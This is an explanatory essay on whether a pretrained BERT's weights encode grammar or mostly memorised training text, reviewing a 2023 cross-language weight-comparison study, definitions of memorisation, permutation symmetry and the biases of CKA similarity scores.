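# Do the weights of a pretrained transformer encode linguistic structure or mainly memorised pre-training examples?

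## The question and the terms it rests on

BERT is a neural network that turns text into lists of numbers, which other programs use to sort documents, answer questions or run searches. Google researchers released it in 2018, and groups in many countries have since trained versions for their own languages. It is a transformer, the same type of network as the models behind chatbots. Nobody programs grammar rules into BERT. It has roughly 110 million adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. Training adjusts them over billions of words of text until the network handles subjects, verbs, endings and word order well. Researchers disagree about whether the trained weights encode linguistic structure or mainly memorised examples from the training text.

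Ruzzetti, Ranaldi and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Linguistic Properties of Monolingual BERTs with Typological Classification among Languages*, compared the weights of BERT models for thirteen languages and found that models for grammatically similar languages tend to have similar weights in the middle layers. They took this as a sign that those layers encode syntax. But they said their most important limitation was that transformers, and BERT in particular, "could be mostly large memories of pre-training examples", meaning examples from the first, long stage of training on unlabelled text. If they are, comparing the weights of an Italian and a Spanish model may amount to comparing the Italian and Spanish texts the models were trained on. They added that this problem could affect any linguistic analysis of a transformer.

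### How BERT learns and what its weights do

In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained a network mainly on a fill-in-the-blank exercise called masked language modelling. The text is cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a list of 30,000. The network has to predict a random 15% of the tokens from the words on both sides. Of these chosen tokens, 80% are replaced by a blank marker, 10% are replaced by a random token, and 10% are left unchanged. In the paper's example, the sentence is "my dog is hairy" and the chosen word is "hairy". The input is usually "my dog is" followed by a blank, but occasionally it is "my dog is apple" or the original sentence. Some chosen tokens are not blanked because the blank marker never appears when people later adapt the network to a task. Since any ordinary-looking word may be one the network has to predict, it must compute a usable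 description of every word, not only of the blanks.

After each batch of guesses, the training procedure shifts the weights slightly so that the right tokens become more probable. The original run took a million such steps, about forty passes over 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. The model was also trained to judge whether one passage really followed another. Forty passes give a network plenty of opportunity to memorise, but the corpus has thirty words per weight, far too many for the weights to hold a complete copy. The memory hypothesis therefore has to be that the weights store only selected parts of the corpus or a heavily compressed version of it.

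The standard version, BERT-base, is a stack of twelve layers. In the design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*, a layer takes in one list of numbers per token (768 of them in BERT-base) and puts out a revised list of the same length. Six main weight matrices, which are tables of weights, do the work. The query, key and value matrices each turn a token's list into a new one. The layer multiplies one token's query list with the key lists of all tokens, and converts the resulting scores into shares that add up to one. These shares set how much the token draws on each of the others, and the layer adds up the value lists in those proportions:

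Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V contain the query, key and value lists of all the tokens, d is the length of a key list, and softmax produces the shares. BERT-base runs twelve such computations in parallel in each layer, and the fourth matrix, the attention output matrix, combines their results. The two feed-forward matrices then process each token separately. The first expands the token's list to 3,072 numbers, and after a simple non-linear function the second shrinks it back to 768. Information about a subject can therefore reach the position of its verb only through attention. Together the 72 matrices contain about 85 million of the 110 million weights. Most of the rest are in the table that gives each token its starting list.

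A network's weights stay fixed once training ends, while its activations, the numbers it computes for a particular input, change with every sentence. Most research on grammar in BERT looks at activations. Researchers feed in chosen sentences and check whether some grammatical property can be recovered from what the layers compute. Ruzzetti and colleagues examined the weights instead, which requires no test sentences. This suits the question about memorisation in one way, because whatever BERT retains from training, whether a rule or a paragraph, must be in the weights. But the same matrices would hold both, so a resemblance between two matrices does not by itself show whether rules or memorised text produced it.

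### Structure, and three senses of memorisation

Linguistic structure here means regularities that hold across sentences regardless of which words they contain. The standard example in English is number agreement, where the verb is singular or plural to match its subject. *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers* (Wei, Garrette and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with the invented noun "gorp". Anyone who accepts "gorp" as a singular noun will accept "the gorp adds nothing" and reject "the gorp add nothing", without knowing what a gorp is. To test BERT on agreement, researchers hide the verb and check whether the model scores the singular or plural form higher.

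Memorisation is a less settled word, and a good part of the dispute comes from using it in different senses.

Verbatim memorisation is the ability to reproduce a training sequence word for word. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, call a string extractable if it follows some passage in the training text and the model produces exactly that string when given the passage. In their example, the training text contains "My phone number is 555-6789", and the model supplies the digits when given the first four words. This definition does not directly fit BERT, which does not continue text. T5 is a transformer that, like BERT, trains by filling gaps, but it has a second part that writes out the answer. For T5, they counted a passage as memorised if the model restored every missing token. In a 200-token passage, the model had to restore 30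 tokens from the other 170.

A model can complete a passage correctly without having memorised it, because some text is easy to guess. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, therefore require a comparison with similar passages that were not in the training data. They found that OLMo 2 32B, a text-generating model, reproduced ten-token endings of unseen Wikipedia passages about 24% as often as endings it had trained on. The problem is presumably worse for BERT, which fills in mostly short blanks with text on either side.

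Counterfactual memorisation asks how much a prediction depends on one example having been in the training data. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it for a training example x as a difference:

mem(x) = (average accuracy on x of models trained with x) − (average accuracy on x of models trained without x)

They estimated it by training 400 small text-generating models on each of three collections of text, giving each model a different random quarter of the documents. Unusual material such as tables, text in capitals and passages mixing several languages scored highest. Formulaic Wikipedia entries, such as those on unincorporated communities in Virginia, scored low because a model can learn the formula just as well from the other entries. They connect this to psychology's distinction between episodic memory, of single events,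 and semantic memory, of general knowledge, including grammar. Grammar does not count as memorised on this measure, but neither does a proverb that appears ten thousand times in the training text, even though a model may well store it word for word. A low score is therefore not evidence of grammar.

Item-specific knowledge is knowledge about particular words, such as which verb usually follows which noun. Wei and colleagues describe an imaginary learner that has only this knowledge, and compare it to early translation systems that worked from a look-up table of strings. Such a learner has no grammar, even though it need not reproduce any passage or depend on any single document. This version of the memory hypothesis is the hardest to rule out by testing a model on ordinary sentences.

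A model could choose "bark" over "barks" to fill the blank in "The dogs near the gate ___ at strangers" in several ways. A model that has the agreement rule would class "dogs" as plural, treat it rather than "gate" as the subject, and so favour "bark". A model that has memorised the whole sentence from its training text would reproduce the missing word as it would a phone number. If the sentence appeared in only one newspaper article, and models trained without that article choose "barks" because of the singular "gate" next to the blank, then the correct answer is a case of counterfactual memorisation. A model with only item-specific knowledge would choose "bark" because that form appears near "dogs" more often than "barks" does. All these models give the same answer, so a high score on ordinary sentences does little to show which kind of knowledge a model has. The rule still applies to "The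 isometries near the gate review strangers", a sentence no one is likely to have written, but a table of word pairs would not help there.

### Three positions

One position is that the weights mainly hold general grammar. Ruzzetti and colleagues lean this way in their main argument, though they qualify it in their limitations. If this position is correct, BERT should handle grammatical agreement about as well in new combinations of words as in familiar ones, and removing any one document from the training text should make little difference. Models trained on separate texts in the same language should learn much the same grammar, and similarities between models' weights should reflect the grammar of the languages rather than the subject matter of the texts.

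The opposing position is that the weights mostly store text seen in training, whole or in fragments. Ordinary language is full of repeated phrases, so a large enough stock of fragments could cover most of the sentences in a test. The fragments need not match exactly. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theory about text-generating models, describes work on "mosaic memory", in which a model pieces together partly overlapping sequences from its training data. If this position is right, accuracy should drop sharply once a test sentence has no close relative in the training text, and two models' weights should be more similar the more their training texts overlap. The position predicts less as the definition of a fragment gets looser, because a model that can recombine fragments of any size, down to word classes, is hard to distinguish from one that has a grammar.

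The remaining position is that the weights encode both, or that the contrast is badly drawn. Wei and colleagues make the "both" version precise by describing a learner that applies the agreement rule correctly but sometimes misjudges whether a word is singular or plural, especially when the word is rare. Such a learner would do well on unseen pairs of common words and poorly on rare words. Its agreement errors should also coincide with errors in classifying words as singular or plural, which we would not expect from either a perfect rule-follower or a look-up table.

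Those who reject the contrast between structure and memorisation usually appeal to analogy. In exemplar theories of language, a speaker stores instances and treats new cases like the stored ones they most resemble, without using a separate rule. *Exemplars in Disguise* (2026) argues that learners built purely from stored examples can look as if they had acquired abstractions first, though its simulations use artificial verb distributions rather than real frequencies. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that text-generating models use analogy, and *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) objects to treating generalisations in language as rules when evaluating models. If this view is right, success on new material does not show that a model has rules, and performance should decline gradually as new words become less like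 familiar ones.

Still, analogy and rules sometimes lead to different generalisations. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) found that people carried a new verb between active and passive sentences even when they attached no meaning to it. The text-generating models made seemingly syntactic generalisations only where an analogy guided by meaning was available. This gives some reason to think the two can be distinguished, at least when the contrast is between grammar that works on form alone and generalisation that relies on meaning.

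### BERT-style models today, and evidence from other transformers

BERT is an encoder, a model that reads a whole passage at once and produces a numerical description of it, whereas a chatbot's model writes text one token at a time. Encoders no longer get most of the attention, but people still use and build them. Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) report in *Seq vs Seq* that BERT-base had 90 million downloads in March 2025 alone. *NeoMME* (2026) lists ModernBERT, EuroBERT and mmBERT among the recent successors. According to *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which presents a new Turkish encoder, ModernBERT has become the usual starting point for models of single languages. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) trains ModernBERT-type models further in French and English.

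The original 2018 BERT went over a comparatively small collection of text forty times, while newer encoders train on trillions of tokens, which may affect how much they memorise. Park, Lee and Kang (2026), in *UltraBERT*, trained encoders on up to 8.8 trillion tokens and found that scores on practical tasks stopped improving after one or two trillion, though the encoders kept getting better at predicting masked words. It is an open question whether the later trillions add finer grammar, more facts or more remembered text.

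Much of the research on memorisation concerns text-generating models and applies only partly to masked models. The two kinds of model have largely the same layers. Weller and colleagues trained pairs of encoders and text generators on the same data with the same dimensions, varying only the training task and the direction of attention. The encoders were better at classification and search, while the generators were better at writing. Carlini and colleagues found roughly ten times less memorisation in T5 than in text generators of similar size, but the two groups of models had trained on different text, so the gap may not be due to masking alone. *Exploring prompts to elicit memorization in masked language model-based named entity recognition* (2024) also points out that the usual extraction test has no direct equivalent for masked models further trained on labelled examples.

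Grammar tests need similar care. A text generator must choose between "bark" and "barks" using only the words before the verb. BERT can also use the words after it, so if the sentence continues "and wag their tails", it can get the plural from those words without using the subject, "dogs".

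## Comparing the weights of BERT models trained on different languages

Ruzzetti and colleagues expected that if BERT encodes grammar in certain weight matrices, those matrices would be more similar between the Italian and Spanish models than between the Italian and Turkish ones. Testing this requires a score for how similar two languages are and another for how similar two matrices are.

The team downloaded thirteen existing models from Hugging Face, a public repository. Four are for Romance languages (Italian, French, Spanish and Romanian), four for Germanic languages (English, Swedish, German and Dutch), and the rest for Russian, Greek, Persian, Turkish and Finnish. This avoided thirteen training runs, but the models differ in more than language. Different groups trained most of them, on texts they chose themselves. The French model comes from Europeana, a digital library of European cultural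 heritage, and the Russian one is an adaptation of a multilingual model. The English, Greek and Persian models ignore capital letters, while the others keep them.

### Scoring the languages

The language scores come from the World Atlas of Language Structures, a database in which linguists classify languages by features such as whether the verb comes before its object. This typological classification ignores ancestry. For example, Latin, Japanese and Turkish put the verb last, but Italian, which descends from Latin, does not. The team chose 18 syntactic features, mostly about word order but including four about negation, and all 12 of the atlas's features on morphology, the form of words. The linguists on the team filled gaps in the atlas, especially in morphology, where they supplied 11 of the 12 values for each of Dutch, Romanian and Swedish.

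Each combination of a feature and a value, such as "object after verb", gets a place in a list, with a 1 if the language has that value and a 0 if it does not. The similarity of two languages is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

σ(L₁, L₂) = cos(L₁, L₂) = (L₁ · L₂) / (‖L₁‖ ‖L₂‖)

Every language has exactly one value for each of the 18 syntactic features, so two languages that match on k of them have a similarity of k/18.

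| Feature | Italian | Spanish | English | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object and verb | verb first | verb first | verb first | object first |
| Adpositions | prepositions | prepositions | prepositions | postpositions |
| Adjective and noun | noun first | noun first | adjective first | adjective first |
| Demonstrative and noun | demonstrative first | demonstrative first | demonstrative first | demonstrative first |
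| Particle for yes/no questions | none | none | none | at the end |
| Values shared with Italian, out of 18 | 18 | 18 | 14 | 1 |

Italian and Spanish agree on all 18 features, as do German and Dutch, so the languages in each pair have the same syntax under this coding. Turkish shares only one value with Italian, partly because at least six of the 18 features involve the order of object and verb, so this difference is counted several times. Two of the twelve morphological features have the same value in all thirteen languages, so they do not affect how the pairs rank.

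### Scoring the matrices

To compare matrices, the team adapted centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure that researchers normally apply to activations. Suppose two networks process the same examples, and the matrices X and Y hold their activations, with one row per example. The columns may stand for entirely different things in the two networks, so it would make no sense to compare X and Y entry by entry. CKA compares patterns of similarity instead: if examples 3 and 8 have similar rows in X, they should also have similar rows in Y. The formula is

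CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ᵀ swaps rows and columns, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The calculation first subtracts each column's average from that column. The score runs from 0 to 1. Ruzzetti and colleagues preferred CKA to older measures based on canonical correlation, because some of those give the same score to any two matrices with at least as many columns as rows, and BERT's square attention matrices are of that kind.

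In a weight matrix, rows and columns both matter, because one set belongs to the numbers going in and the other to the numbers coming out. The team therefore built a larger matrix F(W), with W in the upper left corner, Wᵀ in the lower right and zeros elsewhere, and applied CKA to that:

biCKA(W₁, W₂) = CKA(F(W₁), F(W₂))

Multiplying this out shows that biCKA is, apart from the subtraction of averages, just the mean of two ordinary CKA scores, one for the rows and one for the columns:

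biCKA(W₁, W₂) ≈ ½ · (CKA(W₁, W₂) + CKA(W₁ᵀ, W₂ᵀ))

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) requires each row of one matrix to correspond to the same row of the other. Activation matrices meet this condition when both networks process the same examples, because row 3 then represents the same example in each. In weight matrices, row 3 may instead represent hidden unit 3, which can play different roles in two separately trained networks because reordering a network's hidden units doesn't change what it computes.

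Thirteen languages make 78 pairs. For each matrix, the team ranked the pairs by biCKA and by grammatical similarity, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation. This is +1 if the rankings are the same, 0 if there is no relation and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. They counted anything above 0.5 as a good correlation. Besides the 72 trained matrices, they included the product of the query and key matrices in each layer, giving 84 correlations for syntax and 84 for morphology.

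### Syntax in the middle layers

With all 78 pairs, four matrices had correlations above 0.5 for syntax, all in the attention part of the middle layers. The attention output matrix reached 0.60 in layer 4, 0.66 in layer 5 and 0.55 in layer 6, and the value matrix reached 0.52 in layer 5 (layers are numbered from 0 to 11). Squaring 0.66 gives about 0.44, so even for the best matrix, grammatical similarity accounts for less than half of the variation in how the pairs rank. For morphology, only the value matrix in layer 3 exceeded 0.5, at 0.55.

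The pattern's location agrees with earlier work on activations, which usually finds syntax in the middle layers. The type of matrix is harder to explain. The syntactic features are mostly about word order, so a stronger pattern might be expected in the query and key matrices, which determine how much each token attends to the others.

In a preprint of the study, Ruzzetti and colleagues concluded that "BERT is replicating traditional linguistic models". They were more careful in the abstract of the version published in the proceedings of a computational linguistics conference in December 2023, where they described the similarity between languages as "consistent with" the similarity between weights in the middle layers.

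A couple of unusual languages could produce an overall correlation like this one. Turkish and Persian put the object before the verb, and the 23 pairs that include either of them all fall near the bottom of the grammatical ranking. If their models also had unusual weights for some unrelated reason, such as the text they trained on, the correlation could be high even if the other pairs showed none.

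The next experiment helps to rule this out, though the team designed it for another purpose. They used a clustering algorithm to sort the languages by their syntactic features, which gave four groups:

- Italian, French, Spanish and Romanian
- English, Finnish, Swedish, Russian and Greek
- Turkish and Persian
- German and Dutch

They then calculated correlations using only pairs with one language from each of two groups. The two large groups form 20 such pairs, none involving Turkish or Persian. The correlation reached 0.77 for the value matrix in layer 5 and passed 0.5 for matrices in layers 4 to 8. The link between syntax and weights therefore does not depend on Turkish and Persian, although the 20 pairs come from only nine models and so are far from independent.

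The experiment was meant to trace individual features of grammar to individual matrices. The two large groups differ completely on the order of adjective and noun, and on a related feature that combines this order with the order of object and verb. Ruzzetti and colleagues call these features "polarizing" and suggest that the middle-layer matrices may encode them. This does not follow, because in all 20 pairs one language puts the noun first and the other puts the adjective first. A feature on which all the pairs differ lowers all their scores equally, so it cannot affect their ranking, and Spearman's correlation depends only on ranking.

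The study's table of features shows what does affect the ranking of the pairs. The 20 pairs share between 9 and 14 of the 18 values. French and Finnish come last with 9, while Romanian and Russian are among the pairs with 14. The pairs differ in features such as negation, question particles, the position of the subject, and whether a language has prepositions or postpositions. If the 0.77 reflects grammar, it reflects features like these. A test for adjective order would need pairs that are alike in most other respects, some with the same adjective order and some without.

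The smaller groups gave unstable results, as expected when two groups of two languages make only four pairs. The method did not work well for morphology either. Grouping languages by morphology put Turkish, Finnish, Persian, Russian and Greek together. The correlation between this group and the Romance languages was highest in the query matrix of layer 0, but it also passed 0.5 in matrices in several other layers, with no clear trend across layers. The team did not consider the cluster results conclusive.

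### Training the models on the same speeches

The models had learned from very different text, which the team thought might have obscured the grammatical pattern, so it trained ten of them further on the same content. This came from EuroParl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings in the languages of the European Union, which excluded the Turkish, Russian and Persian models. The team took 50,000 sentences available in all ten languages and trained each model on its own language's version for four passes, again by masked language modelling. They reasoned that texts with the same meaning can differ only in grammar and word form, so any similarity the new training produced should follow the similarity of the languages' grammar.

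The correlations for syntax rose by 0.18 on average in layers 2 to 6. This increase was clearest in the first feed-forward matrix, and smaller but consistent in the value and attention output matrices. Layers 10 and 11, which researchers generally associate with meaning, showed no such increase.

Morphology gave no significant positive correlation on these ten languages before or after the extra training. The result from before that training is more informative because it comes from the original models. Ten languages make 45 pairs, enough for a correlation of about 0.4 to be significant at the level the team used. The correlation of 0.55 they had found for morphology with thirteen languages must therefore have depended heavily on Turkish, Russian and Persian.

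The rise for syntax counts against one version of the memory hypothesis. If the Italian and Spanish models were similar only because their training texts covered similar topics, giving every model the same topics should have weakened the link with grammar, but the link became stronger. However, the extra training was short. Each model was trained on 200,000 sentences, counting repeats, a tiny fraction of the English model's pre-training data, so the models presumably retained most of what they had memorised before. Rank correlations can also change a good deal when the underlying scores are close together, because small changes in the weights can then reorder the pairs.

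A more serious problem is that texts with the same content can be more alike in some languages than in others for reasons other than grammar. "The European Parliament" is "il Parlamento europeo" in Italian, "el Parlamento Europeo" in Spanish and "Euroopan parlamentti" in Finnish. Spelling itself should matter little, because each model has its own list of tokens and processes their numbers in that list, not their letters. But cognates (words with a common origin) often have the same range of meanings and appear in the same phrases, so a translator can go from Italian to Spanish almost word for word. If the Italian and Spanish models memorised their EuroParl sentences, they would hold sequences of nearly equivalent words in nearly the same order, while the Finnish model would hold rather different sequences.

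Memorised sentences would also reflect the grammar of their language, since a stored Italian sentence has Italian word order. The more similar two languages' grammars are, the more similar their stored sentences would therefore be, even if neither model had learned any grammatical rules. Both hypotheses predict that similarity rises after training on parallel text, so the experiment does little to distinguish them.

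Statistical analysis could in principle separate the effects of grammar from those of shared vocabulary, but it would require many more languages. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, compared several measures of similarity between languages: typological distance, a measure from a second database of grammatical features, token overlap and the proportion of cognates. All of these correlated with one another, most of them strongly. Even with up to fifteen languages, they had too little data to estimate each factor's effect separately.

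Translated text is also an imperfect sample of a language's grammar, because translations keep traces of the language they come from. Kunz (2026), in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, trained small text-generating models on English machine-translated from 24 languages. Models whose texts came from similar source languages were better at predicting each other's training text. On a test of English grammar, the model trained on a gigabyte of translations from Swedish scored 74.4%, compared with 70.9% for translations from Arabic and 75.4% for text originally written in English. The Finnish version of a speech given in German may likewise keep some features of German grammar. If so, the versions of one speech would be grammatically closer to each other than the languages normally are. The strength of this effect in the Parliament's human translations is unknown.

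Training the same models for the same length of time on EuroParl sentences that differ between languages could show whether equal content matters. If the team's reasoning is correct, the correlation with syntax should rise less than it did with parallel sentences. If it rises just as much, the cause is parliamentary language or further training in general.

### A map of 106 languages from the same weights

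Shamrai and Hamolia (2025), in *Deep Language Geometry*, also used weights to measure how similar languages are, and on a much larger scale. They worked with three multilingual text generators (Mistral 7B, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 1B) and estimated how much each weight matters for each of 106 languages. Their method comes from pruning, which makes a network smaller by removing the weights it can best do without. For a weight in row i and column j of a matrix W, the score is

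Sᵢⱼ = Wᵢⱼ² / ((XᵀX + λI)⁻¹)ⱼⱼ

X holds the activations that enter the matrix when the model processes text in the given language, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The score estimates how much setting the weight to zero would change the layer's output, after adjusting the other weights in its row to compensate as well as possible. A weight gets a high score if it is large and multiplies an input that is often active and hard to predict from the other inputs.

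For each language, they took about half a million tokens from each of up to three text collections. They marked each weight as 1 if its score was above the median and 0 if not, which gave a string of ones and zeros for each language. The distance between two languages is the number of positions where their strings differ. They averaged these distances over the three models and three collections, then used a clustering algorithm to group the languages.

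The groups partly matched linguists' classification. The adjusted Rand index, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, was 0.434 for 35 branches, such as Germanic and Slavic, but only 0.116 for 18 broad families. The groups were also poorly separated, with many languages nearly as close to a neighbouring group as to their own. The silhouette score, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is high when groups are compact and far apart, was about 0.05.

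Some of the links are plausible for reasons other than common descent. Tajik, a relative of Persian, was linked to the Turkic languages spoken around it, and Latvian and Lithuanian to a group that includes Estonian and Finnish. Vietnamese was placed close to Chinese, although the two use different scripts. The distances were less useful in practice. When Shamrai and Hamolia trained a model on a language together with one of its neighbours on the map, the results were not consistently better than training on the language alone.

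This measurement differs from the one in the 2023 study, in which Ruzzetti and colleagues compared thirteen sets of weights and used text only in the extra training. In the formula above, W is the same for every language and only X changes. The map therefore shows which languages use the same network in similar ways, but it cannot show that learning two similar languages leads to similar weights.

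Shared words are also more likely to affect the map. A multilingual model has a single list of tokens, so "Parlamento" is represented by the same tokens in Italian and Spanish. Texts with similar tokens would probably produce somewhat similar scores even in a network with random weights. Applying the method to such a network would show how much of the map comes from training. The map provides little evidence for or against memorisation, since a network that had mainly stored sentences might well sort languages in the same way.

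### Similarity between languages in multilingual models

Several other groups have found that models process related languages in similar ways. In *Unraveling Babel*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) recorded which parts of the feed-forward layers were most active in Llama and Mistral models for nine languages. French, Spanish and Portuguese produced similar patterns, and so did Bengali, Hindi and Urdu. English was closer to the Romance languages than to the Indic ones, and the researchers think this may be due to the shared alphabet and the many loanwords and cognates. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) reports that a model's activations represent a language's family and its individual identity along roughly separate directions.

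Rakshit, Goldberg and Conklin (2026) made the most systematic comparison in *Similarity All The Way Up*, using twelve models that included BERT and its multilingual version. They fed the models 7,500 sentences in each of 38 Indo-European languages, built a family tree for each model from how much its activations differed between languages, and compared the trees with a published tree of the same languages. The trees from the multilingual versions of BERT and RoBERTa, a similar encoder, were closer to the published tree than those from the mainly English versions. Across eight models, those with closer matches also tended to be more accurate on a multilingual reasoning test (a rank correlation of 0.81).

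Hindi and Urdu were grouped together despite their different scripts, so the trees do not simply reflect the alphabet. The trees also contained errors, such as an unexplained pairing of Greek with Welsh in several models. The main difficulty for the question of grammar is that the published tree is based on cognates for 170 concepts, so it is a tree of vocabulary. A model can reproduce it without representing any syntax. In the Pythia models, a family of text generators with saved checkpoints, the match with the published tree began to appear within the first 100 training steps. It seems unlikely that a network has learned much grammar by then.

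Changing a model's activations while it processes a sentence provides better evidence about grammar. Boguraev and colleagues looked for the part of a model's activations that controls a particular grammatical choice. For example, they ran a model on "The man near the cabinet" and "The men near the cabinet", and searched for a single direction in the activations that captures the difference. Replacing the first phrase's value along this direction with the second's shifts the model from "is" towards "are". They then applied the direction found with English sentences to Italian ones, and did the same for other pairs of languages.

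The directions carried over from one language to another in all four text generators they tested, for subject–verb agreement, pronoun gender, and sentences with a displaced object such as "I know what she saw". The effect was consistently larger than in control tests, such as applying a direction for one construction to a different one. It also held for agreement when they replaced the verb forms with others, so the directions do not merely link a word with its translation. The more similar two languages were in syntax, the better the directions transferred, at every sentence position they examined. Ruzzetti and colleagues would expect this pattern, but syntactic similarity is entangled with shared tokens and cognates here too.

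Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, found a way to reduce this problem. They studied which attention heads, the parallel attention computations within a layer, matter for choosing the right verb ending. They ran a text-generating model on two prompts with different subjects, such as "I" and "she", and copied one head's output from one run to the other. If this moved the model towards the other verb form, the head was involved. They repeated this for 29 languages in models from five families. The models used similar heads for languages whose verbs change with the subject. The heads they used for languages such as Chinese, whose verbs do not change, were less similar to these.

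English is useful here because its present-tense verbs change only in the third person singular ("I run", "she runs"). The attention heads that mattered for English were more like those for the inflecting languages in the third person singular than in other forms. Cognates and alphabet cannot explain this difference, since both groups of verbs are English.

The result shows that the models reuse the same components for the same grammatical task, but they could still use them to look up memorised forms. The prompts had the form "Conjugation of the verb … in present tense", followed by a pronoun. Many web pages contain conjugation tables in this format, and a model that had stored them could use the same heads to find the right entry in each language. Sentences with invented verbs would be a better test.

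No replication of the 2023 study seems to have appeared by December 2026. The newer studies are not a substitute because most of them examine networks trained on many languages at once. Such a network has a limited number of weights, so it benefits from using the same ones for agreement in Italian and in Spanish. Separately trained networks do not share weights, so it would be more surprising if the similarities between their matrices followed grammar. So far, the evidence that they do comes from a single study with one model per language.

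## What a similarity between weight matrices can show, and the controls it needs

Ruzzetti and colleagues correlated biCKA scores with grammar. These scores depend on the order of the units in each network, and two BERT models that start from different random weights have no common order. This limits the possible causes of the correlation, whether the models store grammar or memorised text.

### Reordering the units of a network

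Reordering a network's hidden units, along with their weights, can change its weight matrices without changing its output. Researchers call this permutation symmetry. For example, suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units. Unit A computes 2x₁ and unit B computes x₂, and each gives zero if its result is negative. The output is 3A + 5B, so for the inputs 1 and 4, A is 2, B is 4 and the output is 26. If B is listed before A, and each output weight moves with its unit, the output becomes 5B + 3A, which is the same for every input. But the rows of the first weight matrix change from (2, 0) and (0, 1) to (0, 1) and (2, 0).

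biCKA averages a score for the rows and a score for the columns. Leaving aside the subtraction of averages, the original matrix and its reordered version get 8/17, or 0.47, for the rows and 1 for the columns, so their biCKA is 0.74. In a deeper network the inputs to one layer are the units of the layer before, which can change places too, and then the column score also drops to 0.47. An identical copy of the network would score 1, while a copy that computes exactly the same thing in a different order scores less than half of that.

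Verma and Elbayad (2024), in *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations*, worked out which reorderings of the weights leave a BERT-type model's outputs unchanged. The 3,072 feed-forward units can take any order, separately in each layer. Attention heads can change places within a layer, and so can the 64 numbers inside a head, but a number cannot move from one head to another. The 768 numbers that each token carries from layer to layer can also take any order, but it must be the same order throughout the model, because each layer adds its output to its input position by position.

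The 2023 study also scored the product of the query and key matrices. This avoids part of the problem, because multiplying the two cancels out the order of the heads and of the numbers within each head. The product still depends on the order of the 768 numbers, as does every other matrix in the study.

### Models that start from different random weights

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, used this symmetry to test whether one published model derives from another. They call two models independent if each started from its own random weights, even if both trained on the same data.

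Their theorem has two conditions. First, every ordering of the initial weights must be equally likely, which is true if each weight is drawn independently from the same distribution. Second, reordering the units before training must give the same result as reordering them afterwards. Common training procedures meet this second condition because they apply the same update rule to every weight. If both conditions hold, training is exactly as likely to produce a given model as any reordered version of it.

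We can use this to test whether the two models are independent. We first score their similarity, using any measure. We then shuffle the units of one model at random 99 times, in ways that leave its output unchanged, and score each shuffled version against the other model. If the models are independent, the original score is equally likely to hold any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it ranks first only 1% of the time. An original score above all 99 others is therefore evidence, with a p-value of 0.01, that the models share a starting point. The p-values are valid whatever text either model was trained on.

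Zhu and colleagues also devised faster tests, which pair each row of one matrix with a similar row of the other and check whether the pairing follows the original order. They tried the tests on 21 language models with the Llama 7B architecture. Of the 210 pairs these models form, 69 are related, and the tests identified all 69. One of the models, Llemma, started from Llama 2's weights and trained on another 750 billion tokens, but its units were still recognisably in Llama 2's order.

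A further experiment, closer to the question about BERT, compared two models of the OLMo 7B design trained on the same text, with only the initial weights and the order of the data changed. The p-values for their feed-forward weights were 0.64, 0.79, 0.71 and 0.82 after 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 18 billion tokens. The weights therefore showed no sign of a common order, even though both models had learned the same language from the same text.

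This means biCKA cannot match individual units across independently initialised BERTs. However similar Italian and Spanish and their training texts are, unit 3 of one model is no more likely to correspond to unit 3 of the other than to any other unit. On average, randomly shuffling each model's units would not change the score. A correlation between biCKA and grammar must therefore come either from initial weights that some of the models share or from properties of the matrices that do not depend on the order of the units.

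The same reasoning applies to the experiment with European Parliament speeches. The theorem covers all training, including any further training, so training on parallel sentences cannot align the units of separately initialised models. If the ten models are independent, the rise in the correlations also came from properties that do not change when the units are reordered.

BERT's training complicates the theorem because it uses dropout, which switches off random units at each step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. For a given series of these random choices, training does not treat all units alike, because unit 3 may be off at a step when unit 4 is on. Zhu and colleagues leave dropout out of their main argument, partly because developers of large language models have mostly stopped using it. In an appendix, they prove a version of the theorem for random training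 procedures. It requires that reordering the initial weights lead to the same possible trained models with the same probabilities, only reordered. Dropout meets this condition if every unit is equally likely to be off, so the result extends to BERT.

Shuffling would also test the 2023 finding directly. The test requires no new training, only randomly reordering the units of all thirteen models, recomputing the 78 scores and repeating the comparison with grammar. If the correlation stayed about the same, it would have to come from properties that survive reordering. If it disappeared, that would almost certainly mean that some of the models share a starting point.

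### The chance level of CKA and biCKA

CKA gives substantial scores even to unrelated matrices. In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) compared a 1,024 × 1,024 random matrix with other random matrices with 10 to 250,000 columns, and the score rose with the number of columns. They quote an approximation of P / (P + N + 1) for the expected score of two random matrices, each with N rows and P columns. This is about one half for square matrices and approaches 1 when there are many more columns than rows.

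This happens because CKA compares two tables of similarities between rows, and each table includes every row's similarity with itself. That similarity is the row's squared length, which is always positive, so any two tables both have large numbers along the diagonal. When there are few rows and many columns, the diagonal dominates the comparison.

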